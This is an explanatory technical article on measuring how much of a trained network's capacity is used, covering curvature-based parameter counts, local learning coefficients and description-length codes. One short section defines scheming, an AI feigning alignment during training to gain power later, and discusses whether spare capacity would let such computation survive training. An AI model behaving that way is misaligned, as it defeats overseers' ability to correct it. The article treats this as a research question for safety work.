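# How much of a trained neural network's capacity is in use

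## What does it mean for a network to use its capacity?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. A network's nominal capacity is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one. A model with 8 billion parameters of 32 bits each therefore has a nominal capacity of 256 billion bits, or 32 gigabytes. Engineers can often remove much of this capacity and the network still works almost as well, which suggests that training put only part of it to use. It is hard to say how much is in use because "capacity" has several meanings, and a network can use nearly all of its capacity in one sense and very little in another.

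### Parameters and training

Most parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a weight matrix, and adds a list of parameters called biases. It then passes each result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One row of the matrix, with its bias and nonlinear function, makes up a unit.

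Training usually starts from random parameters and proceeds by gradient descent. Each step runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates the loss, which measures how badly the network predicted them. It then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent uses this to adjust each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. If a parameter's gradient is zero, the task gives no signal to change it.

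Language models are trained in stages. Pre-training uses a very large and varied body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning then continues the training for a shorter time on narrower data, such as examples of following instructions. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. The text was about 200 times larger than the model, so the model cannot simply contain it.

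### Loss as code length

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In base 2, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

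These are the same bits that measure computer storage. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a lossless compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it at each token, in proportion to the token's probability. A token with probability 1/8 cuts the interval to an eighth of its width, so specifying a point inside it takes three more binary digits. A receiver with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the text. The code's total length equals the sum of the losses to within a bit or two, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the compressed text.

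Current models compress well by this measure. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, ran 80 models on text published in July 2026. Google's Gemma-4-31B compressed the text to 6.0 percent of its original size on average, and Alibaba's far smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B compressed it to 8.6 percent. These figures exclude the model itself, which also has to be sent and can be much larger than the text. When Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the compressed text was 8.9 percent of the original size, but the compressed text and model together were about 14 times the original size.

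### The layout of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the design as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel. Each token enters as a vector of d numbers, where d is often several thousand. This vector is the residual stream. It passes through all the layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

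stream after the layer = stream before + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions in the text. It has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own small matrices. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix that expands it to more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the result back to d dimensions. If the heads together span d dimensions and the MLP expands the stream fourfold, a layer has 12d² weights, two thirds of them in the MLP. When d is 4,096, that is about 200 million weights per layer.

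Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Adding a component that outputs only zeros doesn't change the model's behavior, which makes it easy to picture new computation running alongside the old.

### Rank and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) turns an input (a, b) into (2a + 2b, a + b). This output always lies along the direction (2, 1), so the matrix has rank 1 even though it has four entries.

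Changing the last entry from 1 to 1.01 raises the rank to 2, because the output can now leave the line, though it hardly ever leaves it by much. Singular values measure this. The matrix turns the circle of inputs of length 1 into an ellipse, and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, about 3.17 and 0.006. In practice, people count only the singular values above some tolerance. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, counts those above a thousandth of the largest, which gives this matrix rank 2, while a cutoff of a hundredth would give it rank 1. The effective rank is a softer count that takes all the singular values into account and needs no cutoff.

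A low-rank matrix can be described with fewer numbers than it has entries. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but if its rank is 8, it is exactly the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total. Transformers have some low-rank structure built in. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) notes that what each attention head writes to the residual stream has low rank compared with the stream's width.

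### Four questions about capacity

Lok complains that work on growing and retraining networks uses "capacity" to mean parameter count, the ability to keep learning, or the ability to represent tasks. To ask what a network leaves unused, we need to separate four questions.

A network's storage capacity is the amount of arbitrary data it could store. Theorists define this by how large a network must be to fit any N data points under any assignment of labels, as in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026). Morris and colleagues measured it experimentally by training transformers on ever larger sets of random tokens until the amount memorized stopped rising, at a few bits per parameter. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model that can compress them must have stored information about them in its weights. The result describes an architecture and training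 method, and gives little information about what a model trained on ordinary text contains.

How much of its capacity a network uses can mean how complex its learned solution is. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, point out that a network can reach the same loss by memorizing its training data, which takes up a large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution that takes up few. For example, there are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A plain table of the answers, at 8 bits each, takes 80,000 bits, while the rule for adding with a carry fits in a few lines. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that networks trained separately on the same random labels disagree about new images, whereas networks that have learned a real pattern tend to agree.

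A network's compressibility is how far it can be shrunk after training before the loss rises too much. It can be measured by applying more and more pruning, which sets some weights to zero or removes whole units, or quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values so that it takes fewer bits to store. The result depends on the method as well as the network, because a simple solution may be spread over the weights in a way that pruning cannot exploit. A network must therefore have a short description if it shrinks well, but it may have one even if it doesn't.

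Spare capacity is room in which training could add new computation without measurably raising the loss on the original task. Neither a low loss nor good scores on common indicators of the ability to learn guarantee it. In an experiment in *Local Redundancy* (2026), the checkpoint with the most estimated room for learning began fine-tuning with a higher loss than the best pre-trained checkpoint but on average ended with a lower one. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) constructs networks that score near the optimum on common indicators but make no progress on a certain new task under gradient descent.

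A network's room to learn new things is also different from its ability to retain what it has learned. Lok enlarged a transformer from 253 million to 857 million parameters by adding 36 blocks, each behind a gate that started at zero. While the gates were at zero, the 604 million new parameters gave the model only 36 new independent ways to change its output, one per gate. The other new parameters could affect the output only once the gates opened. All 36 ways remained after further training on books and code, but the loss on the original text rose from about 4.8 to 8.9 bits per token.

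### A case where the answers differ

*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) studied small networks that play Atari games. A fixed random encoder turns the screen into 3,136 numbers, which feed a first trained layer of 64 ReLU units. One agent finished at +18.8 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, with only three of the 64 units alive. The other 61 were dead, meaning they output zero on every screen.

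The layer has about 200,000 parameters, so if it were trained afresh on arbitrary data under good conditions, it could presumably store far more than three units could. The solution it learned is much smaller, since whatever the layer contributes to the play passes through about 9,400 of those parameters. The layer is also extremely compressible, because deleting its 61 dead units removes 95 percent of it and changes nothing. Ordinary training cannot put that 95 percent to new use, because a dead ReLU has a gradient of zero. Reusing it takes a different procedure, such as resetting the dead units. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes another, an added penalty that acts directly on the weights and can revive some dead units.

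When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, between 59 and 63 units stayed alive in Pong, so the low count did not come from the game being simple. Norton also checked whether the units that count as alive are the ones the agent uses to play, but the check failed in three experiments, so the 95 percent is more an illustration than a measurement.

### Why "unused" needs a tolerance and a data distribution

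A claim that part of a network is unused needs a loss tolerance, written ε, which is the rise in loss that one agrees to ignore. Changing one weight of a language model by a billionth will almost certainly change the loss in some distant decimal place. If the tolerance is zero, the network therefore uses every weight except those in dead units or exact redundancies, and if the tolerance is unlimited, it uses none.

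The choice of ε matters a great deal. Urdshals and colleagues mostly set it at 0.5 nats per token, where their curves of loss against coarseness of quantization bend, and report that other values gave similar results. That value is reasonable for ranking models by compressibility, but it would be very generous as a standard for calling capacity "unused". In the measurements by Tan and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-0.8B differ by 2 percentage points of the original text size. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 0.65 bits per token, which is less than half a nat (0.72 bits). Replacing the larger model with one that has an eleventh of its parameters would therefore count as no loss.

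The loss is also an average over a particular dataset, so how much capacity appears to be in use depends on the data. A unit that is dead on every Pong screen might fire on the screens of a different game. Averaging also hides rare abilities. If an ability matters for one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on each such token by 10 bits, the average loss rises by 0.00001 bits, far below any tolerance researchers use.

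A single average can be a poor guide to what the bits discarded in compression were doing. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested published, already quantized copies of small language models by asking them to define 429 rare English words. At the most extreme quantization, about 2.6 bits per weight, two of the models had nearly the same increase in loss on a standard Wikipedia text, a little over half a bit per token, but one lost 3.6 percent of its definitions and the other lost 43.6 percent. Compression doesn't always remove rare knowledge first. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports one test in which light pruning removed 19 percent of what a model knew about obscure subjects and 38 to 40 percent of what it knew about better-known ones.

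### Why the question matters for scheming

An AI is scheming if it pretends to be aligned during training in order to gain power later. Scheming requires computation that the training task does not need, such as working out that good behavior now serves a later goal, or checking whether the time to act has come. If capacity is scarce, this computation uses capacity that could have lowered the loss, so training should remove it, but it may persist if capacity is plentiful. Joe Carlsmith adds in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs* that training may also favor simple or fast solutions in themselves, so unneeded computation could disappear even from a network with spare capacity. But the differences at stake may be small, and Carlsmith doubts that training always optimizes hard enough to respond to them.

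## How many parameters does a trained network effectively use?

One way to measure how much of a network is in use is to count the parameters that the training data constrain. The data constrain a parameter if changing it raises the loss, but not if the loss stays the same. Because parameters act together, it makes more sense to count directions, which are combinations of parameter changes, such as raising one weight by 2 while lowering another by 1. The number of constrained directions is an effective parameter count.

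### Counting by curvature

Near a minimum, the loss often has the shape of a bowl. If its curvature in some direction is h, moving a short distance t in that direction raises the loss by about ht²/2. For a network with d parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a d-by-d table called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d are the curvatures along them. The effective parameter count is

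γ = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α)

where the sum runs over all d directions. The constant α stands for whatever holds the parameters in place apart from the data. Weight decay, for example, is a penalty on large weights that adds the same curvature α in every direction. Each term is then the share of the curvature that comes from the data, which is close to 1 for a steep direction and close to 0 for a flat one.

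If a network has four directions with curvatures 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, and α = 1, the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.01, so the network effectively uses about 2.4 of its 4 parameters. This count depends on α, much as a claim about unused capacity depends on the loss tolerance. With α = 0.01 the count is 3.5, and with α = 100 it is 0.6.

The formula also has a statistical meaning. Suppose our uncertainty about each direction has variance 1/α before we see any data. In linear regression, the data reduce this variance to 1/(h + α), removing exactly the fraction h/(h + α). For neural networks the relation is only approximate. David MacKay applied the count to them in 1992, and *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) revived it for deep learning.

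Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 parameters to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. They then moved the weights in a random combination of the 500 flattest directions, by half the length of the weight vector. The network still classified every point the same way. Moving the weights about a hundredth as far in the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

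They also proved that a linear model with k parameters and only n data points, where n is less than k, has at least k − n directions that the data do not constrain. This explains part of the unused capacity in small experiments like the one above. It gives no useful lower bound for a language model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, because the data points outnumber the parameters.

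Maddox and colleagues used the count on larger networks to explain double descent, in which test loss falls, rises, then falls again as networks get wider. Among image classifiers wide enough to reach near-zero training loss, the wider ones had lower counts and lower test losses, although they had more parameters. But the full Hessian of such a network is too large to analyze, so the researchers used only 100 eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue adds less than 1 to the count, so the count could not have exceeded 100 for any network. It is useful for ranking networks, but it doesn't measure how many of their millions of parameters are in use.

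### Counting by sensitivity to the labels

Statisticians use another count, the effective degrees of freedom, which needs no Hessian. It measures how strongly the fitted outputs follow changes in the training labels. When one label changes slightly and the model is refit, some fraction of the change shows up in the model's output for that example. The count is the sum of these fractions over all examples. A model that always predicts the average of n labels passes on 1/n of each change, so it has one degree of freedom, while a model that memorizes every label has n. Ordinary linear regression has as many degrees of freedom as parameters.

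Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapted this to networks that predict yes-or-no labels. Because a yes-or-no label cannot change slightly, they flipped a tenth of the labels at a time, retraining the network after each batch, until they had flipped every label once. They repeated this cycle 100 times. For each example, they then fitted a line relating the network's output to the label, and added up the slopes. The networks had one hidden layer and were trained on 200 examples with random labels unrelated to the inputs.

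| Inputs | Parameters | Degrees of freedom, weak weight decay (0.01) | Degrees of freedom, stronger weight decay (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 binary | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 continuous | 21 | 36 | 27 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 178 | 116 |

Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so the network can give at most four different outputs, however many parameters it has. With eight continuous inputs, every example is different, and the effective parameter count exceeds the actual number of parameters. This can happen because a nonlinear network needs little precision to put an output on the right side of a yes-or-no boundary, so 101 parameters can follow most of 200 labels.

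Other ways of estimating the same quantity can give very different results. One uses cross-validation, which compares how well the network predicts its training examples with how well it predicts held-out ones. For the network with 101 parameters and weak weight decay, it gave 404 effective parameters, twice the number of examples. On real data about 189 births, the two methods gave similar estimates (9.3 and 8.8) for the small set of predictors that worked best, but 125 and 270 for a network given all eight predictors. Zhou and Landsittel prefer the label-flipping count because it doesn't assume that the model suits the data. However, each estimate took about 1,000 trainings, too many for a large language model.

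### Where curvature fails

Measuring curvature requires only one trained network, but the result can be misleading when the loss is not shaped like a bowl. For example, a linear unit with incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂ contributes w₁w₂x to the output for an input x. If the task doesn't need the unit, its best contribution is zero and the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form two lines that cross at the origin.

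At the crossing, every second derivative is zero, so the curvature count is 0. The weights are still constrained, though, since moving both to 0.5 raises the loss. Elsewhere along a valley, one direction is flat and the other is curved, so the count is close to 1 if α is small. The count therefore varies between points where the network computes the same function.

The Hessian also gives a wrong estimate of how many weight settings are nearly as good as the trained ones. For a bowl-shaped loss in d dimensions, *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum as roughly ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a single flat direction, which has an eigenvalue of zero, makes the formula divide by zero. Large networks have many flat directions because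 many different weight settings compute the same function.

### The volume law

Volume is still a good thing to measure, as long as the formula allows for shapes other than bowls. Let Vol(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry, shows that as ε shrinks

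Vol(ε) ~ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. The exponent λ matters most. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined it for the neighborhood of one particular solution, which makes it the local learning coefficient (LLC) of that solution.

Three example loss functions, each with two parameters, show what λ does. Each parameter ranges from −1 to 1, so the possible settings fill a square of area 4.

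- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε form a disk of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w₁², the second weight is free. The settings form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, with area 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w₁⁴, the strip has width 2ε^(1/4) and area 4ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

The crossing valleys of w₁²w₂² have λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the logarithm appears because m is greater than 1. The table compares all four at the origin.

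| Loss | Share of the square within ε = 0.0001 | λ | 2λ | Curvature count, small α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| w₁² | 1% | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ | 10% | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂² | 5.6% | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

For a bowl with d curved directions, λ is d/2, so 2λ can serve as an effective parameter count. It matches the curvature count for the first two losses. For the other two, the curvature count is zero, but the LLC is positive because the data still loosely constrain the weights. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the weights to the finer tolerance takes λ more bits.

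The LLC can be far below half the parameter count. A chain of ten linear layers with one weight each has ten parameters, but its output depends only on their product, and its LLC is 1/2 however long the chain is. Lau and colleagues use an exact formula from earlier work to show that adding layers can lower the LLC in randomly generated linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) reports the same effect in small networks whose activation functions are powers such as x². Its method gives exact values, but only for models with two parameters. For ordinary nonlinear networks, theorists mostly have bounds, such as those in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026).

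The theory also predicts when Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, will favor a more complex solution. After n data points, it favors the solution with the lowest value of approximately nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's average loss and λ is its coefficient. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but a coefficient 50 higher. Bayesian learning favors it once 0.01n exceeds 50 log n, at about 55,000 data points. With less data, it favors the simpler solution despite its higher loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and doesn't directly cover the noisy gradient descent that trains real networks.

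### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander randomly around the trained solution and see how much the loss rises. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights and record their loss.
2. Calculate the gradient on a batch of data and take a small step that lowers the loss. Add a pull back toward the trained weights, and add random noise to every weight.
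3. Repeat this thousands of times. The loss climbs at first, then levels off where the noise and the gradient balance.
4. Discard the steps before it leveled off, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ, where n is the number of data points and β is a setting called the inverse temperature. A higher β makes the gradient count for more relative to the noise.

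In theory, β should be 1/log n. With a million data points, nβ is then about 72,000, so if the average loss rises by 0.001 nats, the estimate is 72.

To see why this works, suppose the pull is very weak. In a direction where the loss is w², the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ). The increase is 1/(4nβ) where the loss is w⁴, and zero in a flat direction. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which are these directions' contributions to λ.

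The pull keeps the weights from drifting away along flat directions, but it also changes the estimate. If the pull has strength g, a bowl-shaped direction with curvature h (now of the average loss) contributes half of nβh/(nβh + g). For bowls, the sampling estimate is therefore half the older curvature count, with nβh in place of the curvature and g in place of α. The values of nβ and g determine how sharply a direction must curve before it contributes much.

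Lau and colleagues found step size the most important of the other settings. Steps that are too small lead to underestimates, because the weights don't get far enough from where they started, and steps that are too large lead to overestimates or make the calculation diverge. Stopping too early also gives an underestimate. If the weights move into a region with a lower loss than the starting point, the estimate can be negative. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing nβ. A high value keeps the sampling local and reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, while a value that is too low lets the weights cross into the neighborhood of another solution.

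The best test of these estimates uses deep linear networks, where the exact answer is known. Lau and colleagues got accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million parameters, after tuning the settings for each range of sizes. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five sampling methods on the same kind of network and found that one that adapts its step size to each parameter did best. They also point out that nobody has proved these methods converge on such networks. The existing proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance in parameter space, but it grows faster than that in networks with two or more linear layers.

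Nonlinear networks usually have no exact value to check an estimate against, so comparisons between similar networks are more trustworthy than the individual estimates. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC fell and the test accuracy rose. The training loss was near zero in most of these runs, so it could not have been used to distinguish them.

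The absolute estimates for language models are hard to believe. Urdshals and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their estimates were in the hundreds, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The settings may explain part of this. They used nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 300 because the theoretically correct temperature gave unstable results. At these values, a bowl-shaped direction with curvature 10 counts for half its full amount, and flatter directions count for less. In the larger linear-network tests, with nβ near 72,000 and a pull of 1, the corresponding curvature was about 0.00001.

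These settings also imply a very large tolerance. An estimate of 100 with nβ = 30 means that the average loss during sampling was 3.3 nats above the trained model's loss, more than six times the 0.5 nats per token that Urdshals and colleagues allow when they compress the same models. The estimates track how coarsely one can quantize Pythia models at different stages of training, so they are informative about relative complexity, but they don't show that a model with billions of parameters uses only a few hundred.

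*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes estimating the local volume at a chosen tolerance, which takes far fewer samples. This is also better for measuring unused capacity, because the LLC is defined in the limit where the tolerance goes to zero. If the loss is w₁² + 0.000001w₂², both weights count as fully constrained in that limit, and λ is 1. But at any tolerance above 0.000002, the second weight can take any value between −1 and 1 while the first still has room to move, so the second weight is effectively unused.

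### Does rescaling the weights change the count?

A well-known objection to all measures based on curvature is that they can change when the network's function does not. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the two changes cancel, so the network gives the same output for every input, but the curvatures change.

Suppose a unit should output 1 for the input 1, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and, with a ReLU, compute the same function. At each solution, the loss is flat in one direction and has curvature 2(w₁² + w₂²) in the other, which is 4 for the first solution and about 200 for the second. With α = 10, the effective parameter count is 0.29 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

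Maddox and colleagues concede this but reply that in practice one fixes the parameterization and compares only networks that share it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since both solutions above are weight settings of the same network. A better defense is that training rarely reaches such lopsided weights. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first solution and about 100 for the second, so it pushes training strongly toward the balanced one.

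The LLC avoids the problem in principle. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of the weights. Near the solution, such a change stretches or shrinks volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed limits, which doesn't affect the exponent. In the example, the strip of good settings is about seven times narrower around (10, 0.1) than around (1, 1), but its width is proportional to √ε around both points, so λ is 1/2 for both.

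This protection holds only in the limit. As Lau and colleagues acknowledge, the volume at any fixed tolerance changes under rescaling, and so does a sampling estimate made with a strong pull, because the pull depends on distances between weights. It is therefore hard to find a count that does not depend on how the weights are scaled and also refers to a tolerance we care about.

Joar Skalse objects that a low λ doesn't show that the network has learned something simple. Lau and colleagues agree, and construct a model with one weight w that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random table of answers. The simple function has λ = 1/2, but the random table has λ = 1/16, because the model implements it at w = 0, where small changes in w hardly affect the output. In this model, the LLC measures how precisely w has to be set to implement a function. Lau and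 colleagues conjecture that in real networks this precision is more closely related to how simple the function is.

### Constraint by the data and room for other functions

All these counts measure how tightly the data constrain a network near its current solution. The loss can be flat along a direction in parameter space for several reasons, so subtracting a count from the total number of parameters does not necessarily give the amount of unused capacity.

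Moving along some flat directions doesn't change what the network computes. In the spiral experiment, moving along the flattest directions changed the weights but left the classifier practically unchanged on both the training points and new points. Other directions are flat because they affect only inputs that the training data don't contain. A network trained on two binary inputs has about 3.7 degrees of freedom, but its 41 parameters also determine its outputs for inputs such as (0.5, 0.5). Those outputs could take many different values without raising the training loss.

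Two directions can also be flat individually but not together. At the origin of w₁²w₂², changing either weight alone has no effect, but changing both switches the unit on. The gated blocks that Lok added to a transformer behaved the same way on a larger scale, since their weights had no effect until the gates opened. Lok also proves that two networks can have the same number of ways to change the output and still compute different functions.

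A network with a high count may still be able to learn new tasks. A high count means that moves in many directions would raise the loss on the original data, but training on a new task may find a route that avoids most of those directions. Researchers study such routes more directly by measuring the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning, which is the smallest number of directions in which fine-tuning can succeed.

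## How short can a description of a trained network be?

A network's description length is the number of bits it takes to transmit the network under a stated code. Unlike a count of constrained directions, it includes how precisely each direction has to be set. The idea goes back to Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978. Under this principle, the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of them (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*).

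The usual illustration has two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a network, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the whole set takes about 166,000. With a network that predicts the labels well, she could send them in far fewer bits, but Bob would need the network too.

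### Sending the weights and then the labels

Alice can send the weights first and then use the network to encode the labels. The length of this two-part code is

L(θ) + Σ −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where L(θ) is the number of bits for the weights θ, and the sum is the network's total loss on the labels yᵢ given the images xᵢ. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that a million weights of 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the labels alone.

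Alice can save bits by rounding the weights, and how coarsely she should round depends on how much data she has. In a direction with curvature h, a rounding error of t raises the total loss over n examples by about nht²/2. Once t is down to around 1/√n, this increase is small and more precision isn't worth the extra bits. With a million examples, the steps are about a thousandth, which takes 10 bits for a weight between 0 and 1. In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction. Specifying the d parameters of such a model takes about (d/2) log n bits.

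In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp found a way to let training choose the precision of each weight. They gave each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. In this variational code, Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α beforehand, training finds a distribution β, and the total cost is

KL(β‖α) + the average loss of networks drawn from β

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, in bits, how far β departs from α. Suppose α is a bell curve with a spread of 1. If β has the same center and a spread of 0.001, describing the weight takes about 9 bits. If the task doesn't depend on the weight, β can equal α, and describing the weight takes 0 bits.

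In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied similar reasoning to the shape of the loss. In a flat minimum, the loss stays low over a wide region, so rough values of the weights are good enough and the network has a short description. They designed a training method that searches for such minima.

### Sending only the labels

Alice can also avoid sending any weights. She and Bob start with the same untrained network and agree on a training procedure, including the seed for its random numbers. Alice encodes the first label with the untrained network. Both then train on that label, and she encodes the second label with the updated network, and so on. The length of this prequential code is

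Σ −log₂ p_θ(i−1)(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where θ(i−1) stands for the weights after training on the first i − 1 labels. At the end Bob has all the labels, and because he has repeated every training step, he also has Alice's final weights. In practice, researchers send the labels in blocks and retrain after each block.

The message can be far shorter than the weight file because Bob can work out most of the file himself. He generates the initial random weights from the seed, then uses the images and labels he already has to calculate how training changes them. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a network with billions of parameters trained on only a few examples. Its weights still look random, so pruning and quantization can't shrink them much, but the seed and the training examples describe the network completely.

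Blier and Ollivier compared several codes on CIFAR-10. Their figures for the two-part codes include only the weights, so the full codes would be longer.

| Code | Length (thousands of bits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a network | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 89 | under 70% |
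| Prequential | 45 | 93.3% |

The prequential code was more than 9,000 times shorter than the raw weights of a network with similar accuracy. It was also half as long as the variational code, even though variational training directly minimizes the length of the variational code. The prequential code is inefficient at the start, when a large network has been trained on few labels and predicts badly. The best network in the comparison needed about 5,000 images before its total code length fell below the length of the labels sent without a network.

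For regular models, theory predicts that two-part and prequential codes have nearly the same length, each with an excess of (d/2) log n. Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions behind this result. Ordinary training also differs from the idealized fitting in the theory, so the large gap between the two code lengths has more than one possible cause.

### Separating the network from the data

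A prequential code describes the data and the network together. The total is small when the data are image labels, but when the data are text, most of the code describes the text. Suppose a model has 5 billion parameters of 16 bits each, which makes its weight file 80 billion bits long. It trains once on 100 billion tokens, with an average loss of 3.1 bits per token during training and 3.0 at the end. The prequential code is 310 billion bits long, almost four times the length of the weight file.

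Researchers often subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the final model. In the example, this leaves 10 billion bits, or 2 bits per parameter. On a graph of loss against training data, this difference is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that subtracts the final loss on test data.

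The difference between the two code lengths is only an estimate. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that each code length is an upper bound on the shortest possible one, so their difference is not a bound. For example, suppose the shortest description of the data and model together is 100 bits, and the shortest description of the data given the model is 80, which leaves 20 for the model. If our codes take 110 and 105 bits, subtraction gives 5 bits for the model instead of 20.

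*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case for the subtraction when the data are labeled. It proves that under certain conditions, the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, under a code matched to the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces. The main condition is that the network must give the training labels at least the probability they would have for someone who knew only the inputs and the final weights. This fails if the network fits badly, or if it memorizes so thoroughly that its weights reveal the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a deep network, or write down the matching code, because both depend on the probability of every possible outcome of training. The difference was negative for three of the 99 networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100,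 and those three fitted their training data badly.

Requential coding, the method of Qiu and colleagues, gives a valid code for a language model without paying for the text. The network that Alice wants to send is called the student. At each training step:

1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches. Bob has the same student and the same random seed, so he can generate the same list.
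2. A teacher, which is a model trained on real text, picks one batch. It follows a rule that makes the chosen batches as random, and as likely, as the teacher's own output.
3. Alice sends Bob the number of that batch, and both train the student on it.

If the teacher and student make the same predictions, the first batch on the list will do, and its number takes almost no bits to send. Otherwise the number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. Bob doesn't need the teacher or the real text. Picking a batch can require searching about 2^KL candidates, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the code length without sending the message.

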